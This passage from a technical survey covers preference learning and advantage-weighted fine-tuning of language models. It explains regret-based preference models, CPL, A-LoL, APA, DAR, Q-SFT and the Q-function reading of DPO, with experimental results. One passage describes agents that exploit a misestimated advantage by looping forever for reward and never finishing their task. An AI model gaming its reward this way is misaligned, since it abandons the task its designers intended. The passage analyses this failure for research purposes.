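| Ordinary, reference policy | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 |
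| Ordinary, best unpenalised policy (Baird's) | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL-penalised optimum | −0.30 | +0.70 | +0.11 |

A positive soft advantage therefore means "better than average" only loosely. Its sign shows whether the optimal policy gives the token more or less probability than the reference model does. Suppose the vocabulary also included a very rare third token with a reward of 0.35. Its soft advantage would be about +0.05, even though its reward is below the roughly 0.40 that the optimal policy earns on average at that point.

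Subtracting $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at each prefix brings the average token score under $\pi^*$ back to zero. The correction is the same for all tokens at a prefix, so it doesn't change their ranking, and in an exact policy gradient it cancels like any other baseline. It does affect methods that use the sign of a single token's score or add up scores over responses of different lengths.

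## Human preferences read as judgements of advantage, 2022 to 2023

The formulas for weighted regression and for log-ratios both start from a reward, but preference data contain only choices. Inferring a reward from those choices requires an assumption about what people respond to when they compare two stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they compare the total reward collected in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead compare how good the decisions were. If this is right, a preference label already carries information about advantages.

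### Reward collected or decisions made

Researchers who train robots and game players from preferences usually show people short clips, called segments, instead of whole episodes. Let $\tau$ be a segment that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$. The partial return model is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} r - \sum_{\tau_2} r\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the sum of rewards inside the segment as the hidden score. Whatever could happen after the clip ends doesn't count. The regret model has the same form with a different score:

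$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} A^* - \sum_{\tau_2} A^*\Big), \qquad A^* = Q^* - V^*.$$

$Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the value functions of the best policy without any KL penalty, so $A^*$ is zero for a best action and negative for every other action. The regret of a segment is $-\sum A^*$, the expected return lost through its decisions.

Suppose a vehicle loses one point per move until it reaches its goal, and two segments both start five moves away. In the first, the vehicle moves two steps towards the goal. In the second, it moves two steps away. Each segment earns −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. If moves have no element of chance, the intermediate values cancel and

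$$\sum_{\tau} A^* = \sum_{\tau} r + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0).$$

The first segment scores $-2 - 3 + 5 = 0$ and the second $-2 - 7 + 5 = -4$, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues also describe a case where partial return ranks a car speeding towards a brick wall above one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, because only the second car has lost any reward so far.

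When outcomes depend on luck, the regret model scores each decision by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

Choices that follow the regret model also carry more information than choices based on partial return. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based choices determine a reward function with the right optimal policies, while unlimited choices based on partial return may not. For example, suppose a gamble gives a reward of either $w$ or −10 with equal probability, and refusing it gives 0. The gamble is worth taking if $w = 11$ but not if $w = 9$. A person who always prefers the outcome with the higher reward ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing in both cases, so the choices don't reveal whether to gamble. A person who judges the decision ranks gambling above refusing when $w = 11$, whether the gamble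 wins or loses, and below refusing when $w = 9$. Random inconsistency in choices based on partial return can help, because it shows how large the differences in return are.

Under partial return, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any choice between segments of equal length, but it can reverse the task. For example, if the vehicle gained a point per move instead of losing one, its best policy would be never to reach its destination.

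### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better using a delivery game, which they taught to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins add 1, and roadblocks cost 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. After some practice, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded data from subjects who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

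On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the observed choice. The regret model is clearly better than partial return, but it leaves much unexplained. Some of its remaining loss is unavoidable because subjects could answer "same", and no model of this form can have a loss below 0.69 on those pairs.

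More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where subjects still tended to choose the segment whose position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the human choices and computed the best policy for each. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model when training sets were small, and both always did when training sets were large. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

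The study shows that people care where a segment ends. It is harder to tell whether they judge decisions or prospects, because moves in the game were deterministic, so the sum of advantages equals the change in expected return. Subjects also knew the rewards in advance, unlike real annotators.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most reward models assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what such a model learns if people actually choose by regret. The partial-return and regret models both have the form $\sigma(\sum_{\tau_1} g - \sum_{\tau_2} g)$, where $g$ is a function of a single step, and training fits $g$ to the choices in the same way for both. If the choices follow regret, the function that fits them is $A^*$. Practitioners then use it as the reward in reinforcement learning,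 which maximises the sum of advantages over all future steps, although picking the action with the highest advantage at each step would be enough.

This mistake is harmless with the exact $A^*$, because the shaping theorem guarantees that the best actions stay the best. The discount factor has no effect, since the future value it multiplies is zero. In 100 grid worlds, an ordinary Q-learning algorithm even learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

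Using the estimated advantage as a reward can cause problems because choices between segments of equal length don't fix the constant in $g$. The best action in a state may therefore have an estimated advantage of 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. If a loop through several states has a positive total, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and will never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to end the episode, even when the best policy would keep going. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem, since adding a constant doesn't change how the actions rank.

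Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the estimate in 1,080 runs. Performance differed in only 75, and in 73 of those the direction matched their prediction, which was based on the best loop's total and whether the optimal policy ends the episode. As a remedy, they extended segments past the end of an episode with steps that earn no reward, so that the constant could be measured against those steps. This moved the best action's score closer to zero but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending an episode still arises frequently.

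Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to language models such as ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2. The developers of these models trained a reward model on comparisons of single responses, then optimised each response as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This choice is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply that pleases now may spoil later turns. An advantage, however, already includes the effect on later turns, so maximising it one response at a time is correct, and the code is the same under either reading.

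This interpretation assumes that annotators thought about later turns, which Knox and colleagues did not test. They also treat a whole response as a single action. They describe token-by-token writing as one way to search for a good response and take no position on it, so their argument doesn't provide an advantage for each token. When two complete answers to the same prompt are compared and the conversation goes no further, the difference in reward equals the difference in advantage, so single-turn preference data can't distinguish the two models.

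### Contrastive Preference Learning

If choices reveal advantages and advantages determine a policy, one can skip the reward altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, did this with a method known as CPL. They use an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, which removes the reference model from the log-ratio identity:

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

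$A^*$ is now the soft advantage. Substituting it into the regret model gives a preference model that contains only the optimal policy:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\tau_1} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \beta\sum_{\tau_2} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

The last step is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and minimise the negative log-probability of the observed choices. With $\tau^+$ for the preferred segment and $\tau^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

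$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\tau^+} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \beta\sum_{\tau^-} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big),$$

averaged over the data. (The full version also discounts later steps.) Suppose each segment has two actions, the policy gives 0.5 to each preferred action and 0.1 to each rejected one, and $\beta = 0.5$. The model then predicts the observed choice with probability 0.83. Training needs no reward model, no value function and no fresh samples.

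Writing the advantage as a log-probability also determines the unknown constant that caused the trouble with endings, because adding a constant to every log-probability in a state would stop the probabilities from summing to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited choices generated by the regret model, minimizing the loss recovers the optimal policy exactly.

With limited data, the loss barely constrains the probabilities of actions that nobody compared. If a state has three actions, and people prefer the first two equally often and never see the third, the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because only the ratio of the first two affects the loss. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Raising the probability of both segments then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close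 to actions that appear in the data.

Replacing $A^*$ with a soft advantage slightly changes the assumption about how people judge. Two equally good actions both have an ordinary advantage of 0, but their soft advantage is $\beta \log 0.5$, or about $-0.69\beta$. A segment that passes through states with several good options therefore scores lower than one in which each best move was the only good one. People have no obvious reason to judge this way, though the effect is small when $\beta$ is small. Keeping the KL penalty instead turns the log-probabilities into log-ratios of the trained policy to its reference model. For segments of a single action from the same state, the loss is then the DPO loss. Work in 2024 developed this link for tokens.

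Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The training data were 64-step segments of behavior from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward model and then trained a policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data. With 2,500 segments and a label for every pair, CPL's success rate averaged 66.6% over the six tasks, against 56.2% for the baseline. PPO averaged 59.9%, although it also used 3.84 million steps of fresh experience. CPL's lead over the baseline nearly vanished, at 65.4% against 64.9%, when the policies worked from camera images and each segment appeared in only one comparison. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours, against 16.5 for the baseline, and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

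The labels in these experiments came from a well-trained agent's estimates of regret, so the results show that the algorithm works when the assumption holds. The evidence from real people is more limited. On four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human preferences each, CPL beat the same competitor on three. It scored 109.1 against 88.6 on one of these, but only 48.3 against 71.6 on the fourth dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the fourth dataset's single annotator followed rules fixed in advance rather than judging by regret. If so, the low score shows how much the method depends on its assumption about how people judge.

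### When the judge does not know the best policy

Regret measures behaviour against an optimal policy, so the regret model assumes that the judge knows, at least roughly, what the best behaviour would be. Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this assumption becomes less accurate as the judge's expertise falls. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best ones hard to find. The regret model still predicted choices better, so it evidently works even when judges have some ignorance of the best behaviour.

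False beliefs are a more serious problem. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a grid with a treasure near its right side. A judge wrongly believes that an agent leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a step left to two steps right. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes the judge does too, can explain this choice only by a large reward on the left, so it infers a goal the judge never had. CPL would train the policy to go left without explicitly inferring a reward.

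Marklund and Van Roy propose to score a segment by its bootstrapped return, $\sum_{\tau} r + V(s_T)$, where $V$ is the judge's estimate of future reward, right or wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together. In the grid, the mistaken belief appears as a high $V$ at the left edge, while $r$ still places the reward on the treasure. They prove that $r$ expresses the judge's real goals if the choices are consistent with some imagined future, however inaccurate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice. Unlike CPL, however, the method requires planning or reinforcement learning with the recovered reward.

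A judge might also know the best policy but not expect the agent to follow it. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that CPL scores each action as if optimal behaviour will follow, whatever policy produced the segment. They replace $Q^* - V^*$ with $Q^{\pi} - V^*$, where $\pi$ is the policy that generated the data. For example, an ambitious opening may be better than a safe one only if the agent can finish it well. A judge who has watched a weak agent may therefore prefer the safe opening. Under CPL, that preference would count as evidence that the ambitious opening is worse in general. The correction requires a record of which policy produced each segment. Cho and colleagues report better results with it on simulated robot tasks.

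In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to test whether people can learn to judge in the way an algorithm assumes. Displaying each segment's regret or partial return moved subjects' choices towards the corresponding preference model. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had the same effect within the game. The partial return training carried over when subjects judged a different game, but the regret training did not. Those taught regret also reported more trouble concentrating and applying the rule, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning it and then a new game was too tiring.

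## Fine-tuning language models with advantage weights, 2023 to 2025

Anyone with a reward model can calculate the advantage of a whole response by scoring it and subtracting the score expected for that prompt. From 2023, several groups used this advantage to weight the examples in ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the text in a training set. The method appealed because it needs little more than an extra multiplication in standard training code, whereas PPO needs a critic and a steady supply of fresh responses, and is sensitive to its settings.

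### Dropping the examples that fall short

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, treat a whole response as one action and train only on existing data. Their method, A-LoL, starts from a reference model already fine-tuned on that data. They freeze this model and attach a value head, a small network that reads the model's internal representation of a prompt and predicts the reward its response would get. The head learns from one sampled response to each of 280 validation prompts, which takes about ten minutes. The advantage of a training example is then

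$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x).$$

A negative advantage means that the example is worse than what the reference model would be expected to write, and A-LoL discards it. On the remaining examples, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A(x,y)\;\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

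The ratio inside the clip is an importance weight. A policy gradient requires responses sampled from the model being trained, but here the data stand in for samples from the reference model. The ratio corrects for this by counting a response double if the trained model is twice as likely as the reference model to write it. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, clipping keeps the ratio between 0.1 and 1.9. Without clipping, training broke down. The probability of a response is a product of many token probabilities, so the ratio varies widely. It fell outside the permitted range for 89% of responses, so the correction for most responses was either 0.1 or 1.9. A variant with a separate ratio for each token reached the limits on only 24% of tokens and produced more varied text.

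It is possible to leave the ratio out altogether. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, who trained models to ask clarifying questions, show why this can still work. Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the data and $w$ any non-negative weight. Applying the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ to the ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_0$ gives

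$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[w(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[w(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is the objective of plain weighted fine-tuning. The two sides are equal when $\pi_\theta = \pi_0$, so any model that scores higher than $\pi_0$ on the right also scores higher on the left. The bound loosens as the trained model moves away from $\pi_0$.

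Negative weights would reverse the inequality, which is one reason to drop examples with negative advantages. But the guarantee then covers only the positive part of the advantage. By that measure, a model whose responses have an advantage of +2 half the time and −5 the other half would score higher than one that always achieves +0.5, even though its average advantage is lower.

Baheti and colleagues' main test of A-LoL used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 143,000 training conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected final response. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the preferred responses, and A-LoL dropped about a third of those. A separate, larger reward model scored the results.

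| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Further ordinary fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| A-LoL with the raw reward as weight | 55.1 | 38.6 |
| A-LoL without the importance weight | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL with a ratio for each token | 57.6 | 40.1 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 |

DPO scored highest, but its responses were more than 50% longer than A-LoL's and more repetitive. Human judges compared both with the preferred responses in the dataset. On helpfulness, A-LoL won 53.5% of comparisons and lost 30.7%, while DPO won 47.8% and lost 42.8%. On safety, the A-LoL variant with a ratio for each token won 63.3% and lost 14.3%, while DPO won 53.5% and lost 30.2%. Each safety figure comes from fewer than 50 comparisons. PPO's very short answers suggest a poor training run more than a limit of the method.

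Replacing the raw reward with the advantage raised the score from 55.1 to 57.3. This change both subtracts the expected reward and drops examples with negative advantage, and Baheti and colleagues found in a separate test that dropping them helps. Sampling high-advantage examples more often also helped. Because the advantage also multiplies the gradient, an example with twice the advantage has about four times the influence.

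Of 50 discarded responses with the lowest advantages, 26 were unsafe, although people had preferred each of them to its alternative. A preference label shows only that people preferred a response to one alternative, which may have been even worse.

Dropping examples also lets a model learn from poor data. Baheti and colleagues trained a small chatbot on downvoted Reddit replies, with the sum of five automatic scores as the reward. A-LoL discarded 48% of the replies, and its best variants raised the total score from 2.87 to 3.18, compared with a best result of 3.28 from training on upvoted replies. The method would have little left to train on if nearly all the data were worse than the reference model's own writing.

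### Regressing the log-ratio on the advantage

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, generate new responses throughout training. Unlike A-LoL, their method, APA, gives each token its own advantage, which a critic estimates as in PPO. Instead of weighting the log-probabilities, they minimise a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

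This method uses the log-ratio identity as a regression target. At $\beta = 0.1$, a token with an advantage of 0.2 should become about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The update raises a token's probability if its log-ratio is below the target and lowers it if the log-ratio is above. Tokens with negative advantages therefore also provide a direct signal, which they don't under exponential weights because those weights are always positive.

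One reason to prefer the squared error was numerical. At $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 1 gives an exponential weight of about 22,000 but a target log-ratio of only 10. When Zhu and colleagues ran advantage-weighted regression (AWR) at that value, the loss exploded, and they had to raise $\beta$ to 1.

A second reason was that AWR measures each update from the model that generated the latest batch, which lets the policy drift. If the advantages stayed the same, ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by ten. APA instead measures every update from the initial model.

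The squared error also depends less on where the samples come from. Weighted regression reaches its target only if tokens appear in the data as often as the formula assumes. APA's loss explicitly includes the reference probability, so in theory any sampling that covers the relevant tokens leads to the same minimum.

On the Helpful and Harmless data, with models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, APA reached a higher reward than PPO and AWR from the same number of samples. It also usually stayed closer to the initial model, although PPO stayed slightly closer at the largest size. On questions from StackExchange, AWR was unstable at every setting tried, and GPT-4 preferred APA's answers to PPO's. But APA failed on a fixed dataset, where AWR did better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fitting the recorded tokens guarantees nothing about the prefixes that the trained model itself produces.

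APA also sets the normalising constant to 1, whereas the exact target subtracts the constant's log. This approximation is reasonable when advantages are small compared with $\beta$. In the earlier example, the reference model gives 0.8 to a token with reward 0 and 0.2 to one with reward 1. The constant is 1.10 at $\beta = 1$ but about 596 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the regression target for the better token corresponds to an impossible "probability" of 596. Most token advantages in real responses are far smaller than these.

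*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) avoids the approximation by working with whole responses. It regresses $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ on $r - V^*$, where $V^*$ is the soft value of the prompt, estimated in advance from many samples of the reference model. With the correct $V^*$, the optimal policy has zero regression error on every response, whichever model generated it. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) uses this property to train on responses from an older copy of the model, which also serves as the reference.

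The soft value gives a different baseline from the average reward. If one of four responses is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. At $\beta = 0.1$, the estimated soft value is 0.86, and the advantages become +0.14 and −0.86.

### A weight from two penalties

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, return to exponential weights but limit the drift. Their method, DAR, applies a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for leaving the fixed reference model and another of strength $\beta$ for leaving $\pi_t$, the current model that wrote the batch:

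$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

Writing out both divergences and collecting the terms in $\log\pi$ turns them into one penalty of strength $\alpha+\beta$, measured from a blend of the two models. The solution has the usual exponential form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\pi_t(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\;e^{A(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

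To fit a network to $\pi^*$ with samples from $\pi_t$, one divides by $\pi_t$, which leaves the weight

$$w(x,y) = \Big(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\,e^{A(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that training has already made more likely. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\alpha + \beta$, a response that has become 100 times more likely has its weight multiplied by 0.63. This small reduction is enough to stop the drift. If the advantages stayed the same, repeated rounds would converge to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{A/\alpha}$ after normalisation, the optimum for the first penalty alone. The end point therefore depends on $\alpha$ and would not exist if $\alpha$ were 0, while $\beta$ only slows the approach to it.

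For each prompt, DAR samples four responses, and a larger language model scores each from 1 to 10. DAR subtracts the mean of the four scores from each score to get the advantage, then divides by the standard deviation to normalise it. Suppose the scores are 9, 7, 6 and 2, these four responses make up the whole batch, and the current model still equals the reference. The table gives the weights for two values of the temperature $\alpha+\beta$.

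| Score | Normalised advantage | Weight, temperature 1 | Resulting change in probability | Weight, temperature 0.05, capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.18 | 3.24 | × 2.19 | 20 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 1.48 | × 1.00 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | × 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.57 | 0.21 | × 0.14 | 0.00 |

At temperature 1, a response gains probability only if its weight exceeds the average weight, which is 1.48. The response that scored 7 therefore keeps about the same probability.

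A pairwise label would convey much less. The judge would prefer the 9 to both the 7 and the 2, and the two labels would be identical, so DPO's loss would favour lowering the 7 in the first pair just as it would the 2 in the second. Labels for all six pairs would establish the ranking, but not that the gap between 6 and 2 is four times the gap between 7 and 6.

However, He and colleagues' main experiments used a temperature of 0.05 and capped the weights at 20, as in the last column. Any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above the mean reaches the cap, so the 9 and the 7 get the same weight. In practice, DAR was close to a filter that keeps above-average responses and discards the rest. Raising the temperature to 0.1 gave worse results. Sampling one response per prompt, which leaves no group average to subtract, worked nearly as well as sampling four.

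### Scores or choices from an AI judge

DAR needs a judge that scores responses, whereas most earlier methods that used AI judges during training asked them to choose between two responses. He et al. tested which kind of judgement better predicts human choices. They took 1,000 response pairs from each of three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), helpfulness and harmlessness. Language models either scored each response separately or read both and picked one.

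The response with the higher score matched the human choice more often than the direct pick did for every model and dataset reported, but the margin varied greatly. On TL;DR, Llama-3 70B matched the human choice 73.70% of the time with scores and 58.13% with direct picks. GPT-4's rates were nearly the same on helpfulness, at 73.81% with scores and 73.67% with direct picks, but on harmlessness they were 79.08% and 55.64%.

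Much of the gap on TL;DR seems to come from the order of the two responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people 27.53% of the time when the summary they preferred came first and 93.80% when it came second, so it evidently picked the second summary most of the time. The agreement reported by He and colleagues is an average over both orders, which balances this bias but doesn't remove the errors it causes. Discarding pairs on which the two orders give different answers, as Baheti and colleagues did with GPT-4, might narrow the gap.

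The comparison also uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't test whether their sizes mean anything. Correlations between judges provide some evidence on this. Scores from Qwen2-72B, the judge used for training, had a correlation of 0.80 with GPT-4's scores and 0.69 with a trained reward model's. The scores are therefore reasonably consistent between judges, although two language models may share the same mistakes.

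### What the weighting adds

He and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on Qwen2-72B's judgements. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's responses with those of the reference model. The win rates below are for each method's best checkpoint. RLOO, a policy gradient method, uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

| Method | Training signal | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
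|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAR | AI scores | 98.27% | 92.67% | 85.84% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four samples | AI scores | 98.07% | 88.26% | 84.37% |
| RLOO | AI scores | 80.23% | 88.33% | 84.59% |
| PPO | AI scores | 65.87% | 72.86% | 82.19% |
| DPO on fresh samples | AI choices | 78.47% | 89.77% | 83.55% |

DAR has the highest win rate on every task, but on TL;DR it barely beats best-of-four, a much simpler method that fine-tunes on the highest-scoring of four samples. Much of DAR's gain over DPO may therefore come from the scores rather than the weighting. The scores can't be the whole explanation, because RLOO also used them and reached only 80.23%. DAR and best-of-four both imitate the model's own best samples.

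Weighting may have other benefits. DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters, compared with 409 for best-of-four, and it led on helpfulness by 4.4 points. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on the best samples loses information because it reduces the reward to a threshold. They report that weighting by the reward did better in their clarifying dialogues. DAR raised a model's score on a broader test of conversation from 8.40 to 8.53 out of 10. RLOO reached 8.50, a difference within the margin of error.

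### Storing Q-values in token probabilities

A weighted loss can also teach a model Q-values. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) addresses tasks with many turns, such as games and online shopping, where a good move may not be rewarded until much later. Earlier methods predicted Q-values with a new output layer, which starts from random numbers and has to fit targets that change as it learns. Q-SFT instead stores the Q-values in the token probabilities that the model already produces.

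Suppose rewards are scaled so that no total exceeds 1. Ordinary fine-tuning puts all the weight on the recorded token $a$. Q-SFT puts a weight $w$ on it and spreads the rest evenly over the other $n-1$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\log p_\theta(a \mid s) + \sum_{a' \ne a}\frac{1-w}{n-1}\,\log p_\theta(a' \mid s)\Big].$$

If $a$ follows the prefix $s$ with frequency $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a \mid s)$, the fitted probability is roughly $w\,\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a \mid s)$. For example, a token that occurs half the time and has a weight of 0.4 ends up with a probability of about 0.2. Dividing by its frequency recovers the 0.4. Q-SFT uses this to build each weight from the values at the next state:

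$$w = r + \gamma\,\max_{a'}\frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a' \mid s')}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of the parameters. A second model, trained by ordinary fine-tuning, estimates $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$. During training, information about the final reward spreads back to earlier tokens. The weight is thus an estimate of $Q$, whereas in A-LoL and DAR it controls how strongly the model imitates an example.

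Hong and colleagues prove that, without sampling error, the fitted probability lies between $Q^*\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ and $Q^*$ for all tokens whose $Q^*$ is not negligible. The fitted probability never overestimates the value, but it can greatly underestimate the value of a good token that is rare in the data. They generate text by combining the two models in the exponential formula, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}\,e^{p_\theta/\beta}$. This avoids a separate policy-training step but requires running two models.

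In Twenty Questions, where each wrong question loses a point, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters scored −13.1 when trained with Q-SFT. Ordinary fine-tuning scored −17.3, and ILQL, an earlier method with separate value layers, scored −14.2. On a simulated shopping site, Q-SFT scored 0.63 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.55, while GPT-3.5 with prompting alone scored 0.60. In Wordle, Q-SFT and ILQL scored almost the same.

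When Hong and colleagues used only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, their method's lead over ILQL grew with model size. This supports their claim that keeping the original output layer preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. But the language models they trained were small even for 2024, and each score comes from only 100 trials.

### The same credit for every token

The weights in A-LoL and DAR apply to a whole response, so every token gets the same credit, as in GRPO. If a long solution fails because of one wrong sign, A-LoL discards all the correct steps before it. The A-LoL variant with a ratio for each token doesn't change this, because those ratios measure how much the model's probability for each token has changed, not which tokens earned the reward.

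When the important tokens are known in advance, a programmer can give them more weight. This isn't possible for an essay or a proof, because nobody can mark those tokens beforehand. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) uses the method for models that call software tools, where only the values filled into a call determine whether it is in the right language. Multiplying the reward on those tokens by 1.5 or 3 improved GRPO but destabilised PPO.

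*Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates a separate advantage for each reasoning step. It samples several next steps from the reference model at each prefix. A critic predicts the expected reward after each one, and a step's advantage is its predicted reward minus the group's average. This assigns credit more precisely, but the result depends on the critic's accuracy. Later methods compute each token's advantage from a teacher model's probabilities, so they don't need a critic.

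## The language model as a Q-function, 2024

Fine-tuning with advantage weights gives every token of a response the same credit, and DPO appears to do the same. Its 2023 derivation treats the whole response as one action, whereas PPO treats each token as an action. Rafailov and colleagues resolved this mismatch in *From r to Q* (2024) by deriving DPO again with each token as an action. The loss function is unchanged, but the new derivation shows that the log-ratio of the DPO-trained model's probability for a token to the reference model's, scaled by $\beta$, is that token's soft advantage under whatever reward the training has fitted.

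### Logits as soft Q-values

For every entry in the vocabulary, a language model computes a number, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities. With a sampling temperature of $\beta$,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\ell(s,a')/\beta}}.$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form if one counts the reference model's log-probability as part of the reward, as Rafailov and colleagues do. Their Q-function, written here with a tilde, is

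$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(s'),$$

and it gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(\tilde Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{\tilde Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The logits take the place of $\tilde Q$, and the log of the softmax denominator, times $\beta$, takes the place of $V$. (Most training software uses a temperature of 1, in which case $\tilde Q$ is $\beta$ times the logit.)

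The soft Q-function in the earlier derivations leaves the reference term out, so $\tilde Q = Q + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The soft value is the same in both conventions, because $e^{\tilde Q/\beta}$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$. The difference shows up when one subtracts it:

$$\tilde Q - V = \beta\log\pi^*, \qquad Q - V = A = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

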